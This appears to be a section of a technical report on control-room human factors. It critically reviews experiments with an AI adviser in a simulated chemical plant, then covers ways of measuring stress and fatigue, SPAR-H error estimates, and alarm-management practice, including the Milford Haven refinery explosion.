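- **Pressure controller failure.** Nitrogen stops flowing into the methanol tank while a pump keeps drawing methanol out. The pressure falls, and the tank could collapse inwards. The participant has to set the nitrogen flow by hand.
- **Nitrogen supply failure.** The symptoms are similar, but adjusting the flow does not help. The participant has to switch to a backup supply, which takes two minutes to start, and slow the pump in the meantime.
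- **Temperature controller failure.** Many alarms arrive, and the manual control for the cooling water does not work either. The participant has to call a supervisor, who sends someone into the plant, and keep the reactor from overheating until the repair is finished.

### How the adviser worked

The adviser combined a learned agent with a dynamic influence diagram, a probabilistic model of the plant that links readings, possible faults, actions and their consequences. The researchers built the model mainly from the physical equations of the process.

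To find a fault, the model checks whether the readings fit together. For two pieces of evidence, A and B, it calculates

conflict = log[P(A) × P(B) / P(A and B)]

where P is the probability of each. A positive result means that A and B occur together less often than they would if they were unrelated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that automatic control is on 90% of the time and the nitrogen flow is low 10% of the time. If they were unrelated, they would coincide 9% of the time. If they really coincide only 1% of the time, the result is log(0.09/0.01), or about 2.2, which signals a conflict.

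The model then adds a possible fault to the evidence and repeats the calculation. If a control valve fails 1% of the time and all three conditions occur together 0.9% of the time, the result is log(0.09 × 0.01/0.009), or about −2.3. This is now negative, so the model accepts the valve failure as the explanation.

To choose an action, the model predicts outcomes up to ten minutes ahead in one-minute steps. For each action, it multiplies the value or cost of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. A tank explosion, for example, might count as a loss of about $1 million. The model recommends the action with the best total.

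The model works with ranges rather than exact values. In the pressure scenario, it recommended switching off automatic control and setting the nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, then gave a value of 5.6. When the agent's value fell outside the model's range, the participant saw only the range.

This limit prevents the learned agent from suggesting an extreme setting, but it does not protect against a wrong diagnosis, because the range depends on the diagnosis. In the nitrogen supply scenario, the adviser first attributed the problem to the control valve. Ten seconds later it checked again, found that the problem remained, and changed its diagnosis to a failure of the main supply. A participant who was only following instructions would have had to notice that the instructions had changed.

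### Faster actions and lower awareness scores

Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared the two groups as follows:

| Measure | Result in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Time to the first action and to the correct setting | Shorter in both tank scenarios; no significant difference in the reactor scenario |
| Overall NASA-TLX score | No significant difference |
| NASA-TLX frustration scale | Lower |
| Other five NASA-TLX scales | No significant difference |
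| SART | No significant difference |
| SPAM index | Lower |
| SPAM scores for each stage | Lower for monitoring and intervention; no significant difference for planning |

The time savings did not clearly make the plant safer. Abbas and colleagues compared how the runs ended, for instance with a plant shutdown, an overheated reactor or a safe state, and found nearly the same results in both groups. The AI group got better ratings for overall performance, but these ratings ranked participants by how quickly they recovered the plant. Anyone in the slower half counted as "poor", even if their run ended safely.

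The papers' summaries are more favourable than their results. Mietkiewicz and colleagues write in their abstract that the adviser can "reduce cognitive workload", but ratings of mental demand, time pressure and effort did not differ significantly, and neither did the overall score. They base the claim on lower frustration and a lower heart rate, and the difference in heart rate was only borderline significant. Less frustration is a benefit, but it does not show that participants had more mental capacity to spare.

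Abbas and colleagues write in their abstract and conclusion that awareness increased. But in their results, the AI group had lower average scores on both SART and SPAM, and in their discussion they describe its awareness as lower. Their printed SART formula is also wrong, as it equates understanding with demand minus supply. The paper they cite for it, *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), gives the usual formula.

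The results support the claim that the adviser helped students act sooner on two of three faults and made the work less frustrating, but their awareness scores were lower. A designer who read only the abstracts could conclude that the adviser reduced workload and improved awareness, which the results do not support.

### What the SPAM scores measured

The lower SPAM index is the main evidence that awareness fell. Amazu and colleagues explain that participants answered three questions aloud while the simulation ran, and that researchers scored each answer from 1 (very low awareness) to 5 (high awareness). The index combines these three scores but leaves out how long participants took to answer, even though answer times are central to SPAM.

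The two groups also got different questions. In the tank scenarios, they were:

| Stage | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Which of two alarms needs checking first, and why? | What is the AI system about? |
| Planning | Why is the low-pressure alarm active, and what do you intend to do? | What was the suggestion about, and was it clear what to do and why? |
| Intervention | What will change in the system now, and why? | The same question |

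In the monitoring and planning questions, the AI group had to explain the AI's advice, while the other group had to explain the plant. A low score in the AI group could therefore mean that a participant had not read the suggestion properly, even if they understood the tank. The researchers could also tell from these questions which group a participant was in, which may have influenced how they scored the answers.

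The timing of the questions also differed. Participants without AI usually answered at around 6, 8 and 12 minutes. The AI group's questions came right after specific actions (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024, *Experiment data*). Some of these participants got their first question in the second minute because the adviser's suggestions arrived early (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*). This gave them less time to learn about the situation.

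The AI group seems to have been a late addition. *Analysing "Human-in-the-Loop" for Advances in Process Safety* (Amazu, Briwa and colleagues, 2023) sets out the original plan, which had three groups, none with AI, and fixed times for the questions. The researchers may have adapted the questions to the new group without considering how this would affect the comparison.

There is some doubt about who gave the scores. The paper describing the dataset calls them participants' ratings. If participants rated themselves, the SPAM index would have the same weakness as SART. The fuller description, in which researchers scored spoken answers, is more plausible.

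The intervention question provides the best evidence because both groups answered the same question. The AI group scored significantly lower on it, which suggests that they were less able to explain what their action would do. This result is still weakened by the difference in timing and by the researchers knowing who was in which group, but it cannot be due to the wording.

Some participants also found the SPAM questions intrusive, especially when they were short of time or facing many alarms. For them, filling in SART and NASA-TLX after each run was a relaxing break. The researchers still considered SPAM more informative than SART about awareness at critical moments.

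### Why awareness might have fallen

Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that participants relied too much on the adviser. Following the ordinary procedures took longer, but people had to check the equipment and so learned about the fault. Qing and colleagues give a similar explanation for their students' lower awareness.

Behaviour in the formaldehyde plant partly supports this explanation. Eye tracking showed that the AI group looked more at the suggestions and less at the procedures, and the group also opened fewer diagrams of the plant's sections. Abbas and colleagues see this as a sign that the adviser had made the task simpler, but it could equally mean that participants saw less of the plant.

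However, not everyone in the AI group relied on the AI. In their paper on the lessons of the experiment, Amazu and colleagues report that many participants preferred the on-screen procedures, and that several did not notice the AI's suggestions at first. Some tried to follow both, thought the two conflicted and stopped using the AI. Their problem may have been having to reconcile two sources of guidance. The group's average therefore combines people who relied on the AI, ignored it or were confused by it.

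Abbas and colleagues found that participants who accepted more of the AI's suggestions, and followed its values more closely, tended to have higher SPAM scores. This is the opposite of what we would expect if reliance reduced awareness. But two of the three questions were about the AI, so anyone who paid attention to its suggestions had an advantage. The correlation is therefore weak evidence of how well participants understood the plant.

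SART cannot show whether participants were less aware of the situation with AI, because it relies on their own ratings and they may not have noticed a loss of awareness. The total score could also have hidden a small drop in understanding if the task seemed less demanding with AI.

### Whether to save the AI for urgent cases

Mietkiewicz and colleagues recommend using the adviser when operators do not have time to follow the ordinary procedures. When there is time, they want operators to work through the procedures and build up their understanding. Amazu and colleagues add that the software should not show its suggestions immediately, so that operators judge the situation first and open the suggestions only if they need them. Some participants had already used the AI this way, turning to it when they realised they could not finish the procedure in time.

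Hiding the AI's suggestions at first would preserve the practice that operators get from diagnosing faults themselves, but the experiment did not test this because everyone in the AI group could see the suggestions from the start. It is therefore unknown whether hiding them would have improved awareness or only delayed the response.

The reactor scenario also gives a reason for caution, because it was the only one in which the AI group was not significantly faster, even though it was the kind of case for which the researchers would reserve the adviser. It had the most alarms and the most complicated response. Abbas and colleagues found that the AI group followed the recommended settings less accurately there than in the simpler scenarios. The reactor needed constant adjustments, which participants had to make while dealing with other alarms.

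Operators would also need enough awareness of the situation to recognise that time was short. An operator who does not realise that the tank will fail in seven minutes has no reason to abandon the slower procedure. In a real emergency, operators would also have to rely on a tool they seldom used, with little time to check its advice. A team that wants to follow this recommendation could have the software display the estimated time available from the start but hide its suggested action until the operator asks for it. The team should compare this version on a simulator with one that shows everything at once, using some faults that leave plenty of time and others that leave very little.

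### How much the operator needs to know

A good outcome may not require full awareness. A participant who set the nitrogen flow to 5.6 could save the tank without knowing why the pressure had fallen. People use many reliable devices they cannot explain, and an operator who tried to understand everything might act too late. If the advice is right, a lower awareness score may be acceptable when it comes with a faster response.

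The formaldehyde experiment cannot show how much reduced awareness matters. In the nitrogen supply and reactor scenarios, the adviser's first suggestion did not solve the problem, but it then changed its advice without anyone having to point out the mistake. Neither paper reports how well participants recognised these early errors or describes a run in which the adviser stayed wrong. Participants therefore had little opportunity to benefit from knowing more than the adviser told them. Awareness would matter more if the AI misread a faulty sensor, or if it stopped halfway through a response and the participant had to continue alone.

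The design team can work backwards from such failures to decide what operators need to know. For each recommendation, the team lists the facts that would reveal a mistake and the facts an operator would need to take over. In the tank scenarios, the operator should know whether the pressure is falling, whether nitrogen is actually flowing and which supply is in use. The operator can look up the gas composition in another part of the plant on a screen when it is needed.

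The team can then test whether knowing these facts helps operators catch the AI's errors. On a simulator, it asks about the facts shortly before the AI gives a wrong recommendation, then records whether the operator rejects the recommendation and how long this takes. Some runs should include no questions, because the questions may prompt operators to check the recommendation. If operators who answer correctly catch more errors, the display should keep those facts in view. If they don't, the team may have chosen the wrong facts, or the operators may know enough to spot the error but lack the time or confidence to overrule the AI.

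## Measuring stress and fatigue

An operator may recognise that the AI is wrong but be too stressed or tired to act. Stress and fatigue are both hard to measure. Questionnaires depend on what operators notice and are willing to admit. Researchers therefore often record bodily signals as well, but these also change with effort, heat, speech and screen brightness.

### Stress, arousal, fatigue and load

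Cognitive load comes from the task, while stress comes from feeling unable to cope with it. Arousal is how activated the body and brain are, from drowsy to highly alert. Fatigue is a reduced ability to work after too little sleep, too many hours awake or too long on one task.

High cognitive load, stress and fatigue often occur together, but not always. A grid operator working through a long, familiar switching plan has a high cognitive load but may feel little stress. At 4 a.m. on a quiet night, the same operator may be tired, with low arousal and almost no load. An alarm can raise arousal and stress within seconds, but the operator is still short of sleep.

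The team has to know which condition it is dealing with because the remedies differ. A simpler display can reduce load, and practising for a rare fault can make it less stressful, but neither makes up for lost sleep.

### What acute stress does to control work

Stress tends to narrow attention. In 1959, the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook argued that as arousal rises, people use fewer of the cues around them and drop the less central ones first. This helps when the dropped cues are distractions, but does harm when one of them indicates the cause of a fault, as the flow alarm did in the earlier example of the failed cooling pump.

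People under stress also rely more on habit. An operator who has cleared ten pressure alarms by resetting a controller may reset it again even when the cause is a stopped pump. Emergency training uses this tendency by turning the right first steps into habits, but only for faults that someone foresaw.

Communication often gets worse too. Operators may shorten their messages, skip readbacks or stop telling colleagues what they are doing, which makes their mistakes harder for others to catch.

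Evaluators can look for signs of stress and fatigue in simulator recordings by counting how often operators look away from the main alarm or repeat a remedy that has already failed, and how many instructions colleagues read back. These counts are a better guide to safety than a pulse reading, although a difficult fault can produce the same behaviour in a calm crew.

### The disputed curve

Many textbooks describe the relationship between arousal and performance as an inverted U, with performance best at moderate arousal and poor when arousal is very low or very high. In *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011) treat a version of this curve as fact and tell analysts that a little stress can help operators stay focused.

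The inverted-U curve is usually traced to an experiment that Robert Yerkes and John Dodson published in 1908. They trained mice to choose the brighter of two boxes and gave them electric shocks for mistakes. When the boxes were hard to tell apart, the mice learned fastest with shocks of medium strength. When the difference was obvious, stronger shocks made them learn faster. The inverted U therefore did not appear in every task, and the experiment tested how mice learn under punishment rather than how trained people work under pressure.

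Critics also object that arousal is not a single quantity, since a frightened person and an excited one can have the same pulse. The curve is also hard to disprove, because a supporter can explain an operator's poor performance afterwards by saying that arousal was either too low or too high.

Drowsiness and panic probably both harm performance. But a team cannot tell from an operator's heart rate where that person is on the curve relating arousal to performance, and the curve does not justify making a control room more stressful to keep people alert.

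### Stress in an error estimate

SPAR-H, the method for estimating human error introduced earlier, includes stress as a multiplier on the error probability. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) lists a multiplier of two for high stress and five for extreme stress. Unexpected alarms or loud, continuous noise can count as high stress. Extreme stress is more likely when a threat appears suddenly and lasts, or when operators fear for their safety or their professional standing.

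Fatigue comes under a separate factor called fitness for duty. If an operator can still do the job but does it worse, for example after long duty hours, the multiplier is five.

Suppose an operator has to diagnose a failed pump and then start the spare. Under high stress, the probability of a wrong diagnosis is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, and the probability of a wrong action is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002. The probability of at least one error is

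0.02 + 0.002 − (0.02 × 0.002) ≈ 0.022

The subtraction avoids counting cases with both errors twice. The same calculation for other conditions gives:

| Condition | Wrong diagnosis | Wrong action | At least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| High stress | 2% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Extreme stress | 5% | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| High stress and fatigue | 10% | 1% | 10.9% |

Whaley and colleagues warn against counting one cause under two factors. If the time available is barely adequate, SPAR-H raises the probability of a wrong diagnosis to 10%. Adding high stress would raise it to 20%, even if the lack of time was the only source of stress.

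The multipliers are less precise than they look. The stress values come from THERP, a 1983 handbook of human error rates. For a diagnosis under extreme stress, THERP gives an error probability of 25%, five times the SPAR-H figure. Boring and Blackman explain that data on extreme stress are scarce, partly because it would be unethical to subject people to it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) acknowledges that many conventional methods of this kind lack a strong basis in data and can give very uncertain results. In its newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, the NRC lists mental fatigue separately from time pressure and stress.

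In SPAR-H, changing the stress level from high to normal halves the calculated error probability. To claim on this basis that AI support halves errors by making the work less stressful, a supplier would need good evidence that stress had fallen, which the available measurements seldom provide.

### What the body's signals measure

| Signal | What it measures | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|
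| Heart rate | Heartbeats per minute | Movement, speech, caffeine, heat |
| Heart rate variability | Differences in the time between beats, which often shrink under stress or effort | Breathing, posture, age, fitness |
| Skin conductance | Activity of the sweat glands | Heat, humidity, movement, a loose sensor |
| Skin temperature | Mainly blood flow near the skin, which stress often reduces in the hands | Room temperature, clothing, sensor position |
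| Cortisol | A hormone, usually measured in saliva, that peaks some 20 to 30 minutes after a stressful event starts | Time of day, sleep, food, medicines |
| Pupil size | How wide the pupil is, which increases with effort and arousal | Room lighting, screen brightness |
| Brain activity (EEG) | Electrical signals at the scalp | Eye and muscle movements, loose electrodes, drowsiness |

Most of these signals cannot distinguish stress from effort, because the body prepares for both in similar ways. An operator's heart may beat faster because of fear, hard concentration or recent physical activity.

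The signals also differ in speed. Skin conductance changes within seconds, so the team can match a rise to a particular alarm. Cortisol changes too slowly for the team to tell apart the effects of two alarms five minutes apart, but it can help them compare whole work periods. It is normally high after waking and low around midnight, so the team has to compare samples taken at the same time of day.

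### Measurements on controllers and volunteers

*Effects of Work Demands on Immunoglobulin A and Cortisol in Air Traffic Controllers* (Zeier, Brauchli and Joller-Jemelka, 1996) reports a field study in which 158 controllers gave saliva samples before and after periods of work. Their cortisol rose during the work, and the rise was related to how much work they had. This shows that the job affects the body, but not whether the controllers felt unable to cope or were simply working hard.

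*Automatic Classification of Subjective Time Perception Using Multi-modal Physiological Data* (2024) describes an experiment at the control tower of a military airport. Controllers wore a small device that recorded their pulse and skin conductance during 48 sequences of about three minutes each. The easiest task involved one helicopter whose pilot spoke Greek, and the hardest involved two helicopters and radio calls in English, which was not the controllers' native language. The controllers used their own workplace and radio, which made the task more realistic than most laboratory work. But a second helicopter can also require more talking, and speech alone changes breathing and heart rate.

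Heat also complicates these measurements. *A neuroergonomics model to evaluating nuclear power plants operators' performance* (2024) describes an experiment in which 30 trained volunteers did nuclear operators' tasks in four climates, from 25°C with 60% humidity to 40°C with 90%. The researchers recorded heart and brain signals and had usable data from 26 people. Such conditions matter if a control room loses its air conditioning during an emergency. However, the body has to cool itself whatever the task, so a faster pulse at 40°C is weak evidence of how hard the task is. The team should record the room temperature with every measurement.

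It is still hard to tell stress from mental effort using brain signals. In *EEG-Based Analysis of Air Traffic Conflict* (Trapsilawati, Herliansyah and colleagues, 2019), 15 participants resolved six kinds of conflict between aircraft. Converging and crossing paths led to higher stress and lower situational awareness than overtaking did. They also led to stronger theta waves, a slow rhythm in the brain's electrical activity, at the sides and towards the back of the head. Those conflicts may also have been harder to resolve, so the stronger waves could reflect mental effort rather than stress.

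Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal EEG and Eye-Tracking Assessment of Perceived Mental Workload and Situation Awareness*, recorded brain signals and eye movements from 30 participants during a simulated monitoring task. People who reported a higher workload had weaker theta waves at the front of the head in some stages of the task, although researchers usually associate stronger frontal theta with mental effort. The two experiments do not contradict each other, because they used different tasks and found the changes in different parts of the brain, but they show that a team cannot treat theta waves as a simple gauge of stress or load.

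The eye data were somewhat more consistent. Rapid eye movements differed between people who rated their situational awareness higher and those who rated it lower. Xiao and colleagues did not measure stress, and they regard all these signals as candidates that need further testing.

Amazu and Mietkiewicz (2025) point out in *Managing the unexpected* that operators may find eye trackers and EEG caps too intrusive for daily work. The paper uses records of the process and of people's actions in a simulator to predict whether someone would respond correctly to an alarm. Control rooms already store such records, so operators would not have to wear anything. But a late or hesitant response in a log does not show whether the operator was stressed, tired or confused.

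### Bodily data from the formaldehyde plant

Three analyses used physiological data from the formaldehyde plant experiment, which compared students with and without an AI adviser. In the table, p is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if the AI had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

| Measure with AI, compared with no AI | First analysis (2024), 31 people | Abbas and colleagues (2024), 47 people | Third analysis (2025), 41 people |
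|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | Lower, borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.09, depending on the test) | Lower, not tested | No significant difference (p = 0.148) |
| Skin conductance | No significant difference | Higher, not tested | No significant difference |
| Skin temperature | No significant difference | Higher, not tested | No significant difference (p = 0.633) |
| Pupil size | Not included | Smaller, not tested | Smaller (p = 0.0029) |

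In the first analysis, the lower heart rate was taken as a hint that AI support could reduce stress. Abbas and colleagues then scaled each measure to a range of 0 to 1, averaged it over the three faults and compared the groups on a chart. The AI group had higher skin conductance, which suggested more arousal, but also a lower heart rate, which suggested less.

Abbas and colleagues suggest that the parasympathetic nerves, which calm the body and slow the heart, may have been less active in the AI group. But less activity should raise the pulse, so this would not explain why the group's pulse was lower. Without a significance test, chance is at least as good an explanation.

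*Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) is the third and most careful analysis. It adjusted for each person's baseline, which matters because resting heart rates vary widely. After this adjustment, only pupil size differed significantly between the groups.

The paper lists heart rates that are 7 to 9 beats a minute lower with AI and describes them as corrected for baseline. But its statistical table implies a corrected difference of only about two or three beats, so most of the gap was probably already there at baseline.

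Relative to the breaks, skin conductance was lower with AI during the two tank faults but higher during the reactor fault, the most complex of the three. These results do not support the claim, also made by Mietkiewicz and colleagues, that the other signals showed consistent trends towards less stress with AI.

The pupil result is the strongest, and they call it strong evidence of a lower cognitive load. There are several reasons to be more cautious:

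- Only the AI group's screen had the advice panel, and this group looked at it often. If the panel was brighter than what the other group was looking at, it could have made their pupils smaller. The baseline came from the period before the first critical alarm, so correcting for it would not remove the effect of advice that appeared later.
- Pupil size did not differ significantly between the three faults (p = 0.768), although the researchers had designed them to be increasingly difficult. If pupil size was tracking load, it should have increased with difficulty.
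- The analysis appears to treat up to three measurements from the same person as if they came from different people, which can make a result look more certain than it is.

The experiment did not clearly show that AI raised or lowered stress. The smaller pupils may reflect less effort, but of the workload ratings described earlier, only frustration was lower with the AI. The groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a real effect, and the students were not responsible for an actual plant. A repeat of the experiment should match the brightness of the screens and give the group without AI a panel of similar size.

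### How AI could add stress

AI support can also cause stress, especially if operators remain responsible for decisions they can hardly influence. In *Job Demands, Job Decision Latitude, and Mental Strain*, Karasek (1979) found in surveys of American and Swedish workers that strain was greatest in jobs that combined high demands with little freedom to decide. The air traffic controller described earlier is in a similar position when the 30 seconds for objecting to the AI's manoeuvre run out while they are on the radio.

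Advice can put pressure on operators even when they are free to reject it. If the system records every recommendation, operators may expect blame for overruling a correct one, or may be asked why they followed a wrong one without checking it. False alerts add to the strain because any alert could be real. Wearing sensors could itself be stressful if operators think managers will see the data.

These risks are plausible, but there is little direct evidence of them from control rooms. In the formaldehyde experiment, Abbas and colleagues found that participants who trusted the AI more tended to have a lower pulse and lower skin conductance. But participants who felt more strongly that the AI added to their workload also had lower skin conductance and reacted faster, which the researchers found contradictory. They compared dozens of measures in one small group, so some of these links may be due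 to chance.

A design team can test whether operators are stressed by feeling responsible for outcomes they cannot control by giving the same crew two versions of the AI, one that waits for approval and one that acts unless someone objects. After each run, the team asks operators how stressed they felt, whether they could have changed the outcome and whether they would accept responsibility for it. If operators feel responsible but powerless, they need more time, a real way to intervene or a formal change in who is responsible, rather than a calmer colour scheme.

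### Fatigue, night work and breaks

Long shifts, night work and missed breaks cause fatigue no matter how good the interface is. Whaley and colleagues note that even people used to night shifts think less clearly in the early morning than during the day. Many people also become drowsy in the early afternoon.

*Shift Work, Safety and Productivity* (Folkard and Tucker, 2003) combines earlier studies of accidents and injuries at work. The risk was about 30% higher on night shifts than on morning shifts. It also rose over successive nights, and was about 36% higher on the fourth night than on the first. These figures suggest that the number of consecutive nights matters as well as the length of each shift, but because they come mostly from industrial workplaces, they do not predict how often a control-room operator will misread a screen.

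Breaks have to be part of the staffing plan. An operator cannot leave the console unless another qualified person takes over, and that person needs time to learn what is going on. Leaving the AI to monitor the process during a break would mean that nobody is supervising it.

Fatigue is easier to measure than stress. The Karolinska Sleepiness Scale asks people to rate how sleepy they are from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). It takes a few seconds, but tired people may not realise how impaired they are. In the psychomotor vigilance test, a person watches a screen, usually for ten minutes, and presses a button whenever a signal appears. The researcher counts responses slower than half a second, which reveal lapses of attention that people may not notice, but someone has to cover the console during the test. A sleep diary helps explain the results.

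None of these measures shows whether a tired operator can still check an AI's advice. Trials often take place during the day with rested participants, so they can miss the effect of fatigue on this checking. The team should run some simulator sessions at about 4 a.m., near the end of a real run of night shifts, and compare them with daytime sessions that use equally difficult faults. Both sets of sessions should include some wrong advice from the AI. If crews accept more of the wrong advice at night, the team should review the roster and the number of staff on duty before it redesigns the display.

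## Designing alarms and AI notifications

Tired, busy or stressed operators depend on alarms to notice what they would otherwise miss. Each unnecessary alarm or AI message makes this harder. The team should therefore fix the ordinary alarms before adding AI to them.

### What deserves an alarm

An alarm should mean that something is abnormal and the operator has to act in time to prevent harm. If no action is needed, or the action isn't urgent, the message should be delivered less intrusively.

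Two documents guide much of this work in process plants. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) is the fourth edition of a guide known as EEMUA 191, from an association of companies that use industrial equipment. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) is the second edition of the international standard IEC 62682, which is closely related to the American standard ISA-18.2. The guide separates alarms from alerts, events and prompts. In a chemical plant, the division might look like this:

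| Message | What the operator does | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Coolant flow is low | Starts the spare pump within eight minutes | Alarm |
| AI predicts that a pump bearing will fail within a week | Tells maintenance during the shift | Alert, without sound |
| Spare pump has started automatically | Nothing | Event, kept in the log |
| Next batch is ready to start | Confirms when convenient | Prompt |

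For each proposed alarm, the team writes down the operator's action, the consequence of doing nothing and the time allowed, which IEC calls the allowable response time. This time starts at the alarm, so an earlier sign of the problem would give the operator longer to act. AI output needs the same treatment, so a message such as "Unusual vibration, 82% confidence" is not an alarm until someone has decided what the operator should do about it.

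### How many alarms one operator can handle

Emerson, which sells control systems, publishes a table of typical targets and the limits beyond which a plant should act. The values are similar to those in ISA-18.2.

| Measure, per operator | Target | Take action |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | Under 288 | Over 432 |
| Average alarms per hour | Under 12 | Over 18 |
| Average alarms per ten minutes | 1–2 | Over 3 |
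| Ten-minute periods with more than ten alarms | Under 1% | Over 5% |
| Share of alarms with high priority | About 5% | Over 15% |
| Share of alarms from the ten most frequent sources | 1–5% or less | Over 20% |

Earlier editions of EEMUA 191 described twelve alarms an hour, which leaves an average of five minutes for each, as manageable in steady operation. They described one alarm every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable.

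Alarm rates need a separate limit for upsets because a daily average can look acceptable even if operators were overloaded for ten minutes. For the first ten minutes after a major upset, the earlier editions described up to ten alarms as manageable, 20 to 100 as hard to cope with, and more than 100 as so excessive that operators would probably stop using the alarm system. The 2024 edition has a separate section on workload in abnormal operation, so a team writing a contract should use the limits in that section.

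An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of when a flood starts, and considers it over when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. A week contains 1,008 ten-minute periods, so a plant could just meet the 1% target and still have more than ten alarms in about ten of them.

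These limits are rules of thumb. Three alarms that each require a call to a field worker may take longer to handle than ten that each need one click. The team should count the alarms it expects to occur together and also check that operators have time to handle them.

### 275 alarms in 11 minutes

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Lightning started a fire, and staff shut down most of the affected units but kept one running. About five hours later, 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped from that unit and exploded. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains that pumps kept sending liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve was closed, although the control system showed it as open.

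HSE recorded 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or 25 a minute (full investigation report, 1997). Even if the two operators had divided them equally, each would have had about five seconds per alarm. According to HSE's guidance on alarm handling, 87% of the refinery's 2,040 alarms were displayed as high priority, although many were only informative. The priorities therefore gave the operators little help in choosing where to look.

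The control-room graphics also lacked a process overview comparing the liquid entering the vessel with the liquid leaving it, which could have shown that the valve reading was false. A shorter alarm list would have given the operators more time to look for the error, but would not have corrected the reading.

### Removing alarms and setting priorities

Suppose, as an invented example, that a failed cooling pump produces 40 alarms in ten minutes. The team could reduce them as follows:

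| Step | Alarms left |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 |
| Remove alarms that need no action | 26 |
| Stop alarms from repeating | 18 |
| Set priorities: 1 high, 3 medium, 14 low | 18 |
| Suppress expected consequences of the stopped pump | 7 |

Removing alarms is the safest first step because it requires no judgment during an upset. The ten most frequent sources are good candidates, since a few badly chosen settings often produce many of the unnecessary alarms. Some alarms repeat because a reading hovers around its limit. A deadband prevents this by setting different values for triggering and clearing the alarm. For example, a pressure alarm might start at 80 bar and clear only below 78. A short delay can filter out brief spikes, but the team has to subtract that delay from the operator's time to respond.

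An alarm's priority should depend on how serious the consequence is and how soon it will come. The equipment's name is a poor guide, because a minor fault on an important reactor can wait while a small leak elsewhere may need attention now. Setting priorities helps the operator decide where to start, although it does not shorten the list of alarms.

### A test of priority colours

In the formaldehyde plant project discussed earlier for its AI adviser, Amazu and colleagues also compared prioritised and unprioritised alarms. One group saw high-, medium- and low-priority alarms in red, orange and yellow, while another saw every alarm in white. Both groups used paper procedures and had no AI. Amazu and Mietkiewicz analysed results from 22 people with white alarms and 23 with coloured ones.

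The colours made little difference in the two tank scenarios, which had few alarms. In the reactor scenario, which produced a flood of alarms, the group with colours kept the temperature from spiking for longer (p = 0.002) and failed less often (p = 0.034). That duration is the "response time" for this scenario, so longer times were better. The groups had similar numbers of alarms, which suggests that the colours helped people choose which alarms to respond to, rather than prevent alarms.

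However, the group with colours set the cooling less accurately (p = 0.008). Seven of the 31 tests the paper lists for this comparison were significant, and chance alone would produce one or two. Even so, the results favour setting priorities before an alarm flood occurs, which costs far less than building an AI.

It is less certain how priorities compare with more advanced support. Amazu and Mietkiewicz used two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success in the flood:

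| Support | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| White alarms, paper procedures | 22% | 31% |
| Coloured alarms, paper procedures | 52% | 38% |
| Coloured alarms, on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| Coloured alarms, on-screen procedures, AI adviser | 31% | 45% |

The researchers conclude that coloured alarms with paper procedures worked best in the hardest scenario. Only the Bayesian network, a model of how the variables depend on one another, supports this. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the variables into a probability, ranks the AI group first. Error rates did not differ significantly when the researchers moved from paper to on-screen procedures (p = 0.555) or added the AI (p = 0.176). This experiment is therefore not a sound basis for choosing between paper and AI.

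### Suppressing the consequences of a known cause

If the operator already has an alarm for a stopped cooling pump, alarms for low flow and rising temperatures downstream may add nothing. A rule can hide them while the pump is stopped.

Such a rule is safe only while the hidden alarms require the same action as the visible one. If the temperature keeps rising after the spare pump starts, there may be a second fault, and the operator needs a new alarm. The team could therefore suppress the first temperature alarm but keep the one at a higher limit, where the operator has to shut down the reactor. The display should also show how many alarms the rule is hiding and let the operator see them all with one click.

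Engineers can search old alarm records for alarms that could be suppressed. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* (Herdt, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2025) cites one such analysis, which found that two main alarms would have been enough during a three-day alarm flood. But alarms that always occurred together in the past may have different causes next time, so an engineer who knows the process should approve each suppression rule.

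### Adding AI to the alarms that remain

Fixed rules cover only combinations that someone foresaw. AI might help with the others by grouping alarms that probably share a cause, ranking them or summarising them in a sentence. In the pump example, the AI would process seven alarms instead of 40, and the operator could still read all seven if the AI failed.

In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) notes that nuclear plant operators often read alarms as a pattern, for an overview of the plant. Bye therefore suggests that even large language models might be useful as an extra adviser alongside the operators' own analysis, but leaves open whether such a model should offer possible causes or a final diagnosis, and whether operators would trust it when it was wrong. The paper, presented in July 2026, reports no test with operators.

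Reliability is a serious obstacle. Bye notes that 94% correct answers may be good enough in some applications, while nuclear process control works with failure rates of around one in a million. A model that is right 94% of the time makes 60,000 errors in a million answers. An AI adviser whose answers operators can check does not have to be as reliable as a shutdown system, but operators then need enough time to check them during an alarm flood.

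An AI filter can hide an important alarm because it has the fewest examples of rare faults, and because two unrelated faults at once can look like one familiar fault. The AI should be allowed to reorder or group alarms, but not to remove a high-priority alarm from view. Operators also need to know whether the filter is running. Otherwise, they could take an empty alarm list as a sign that nothing is wrong, as grid operators did in the 2003 blackout.

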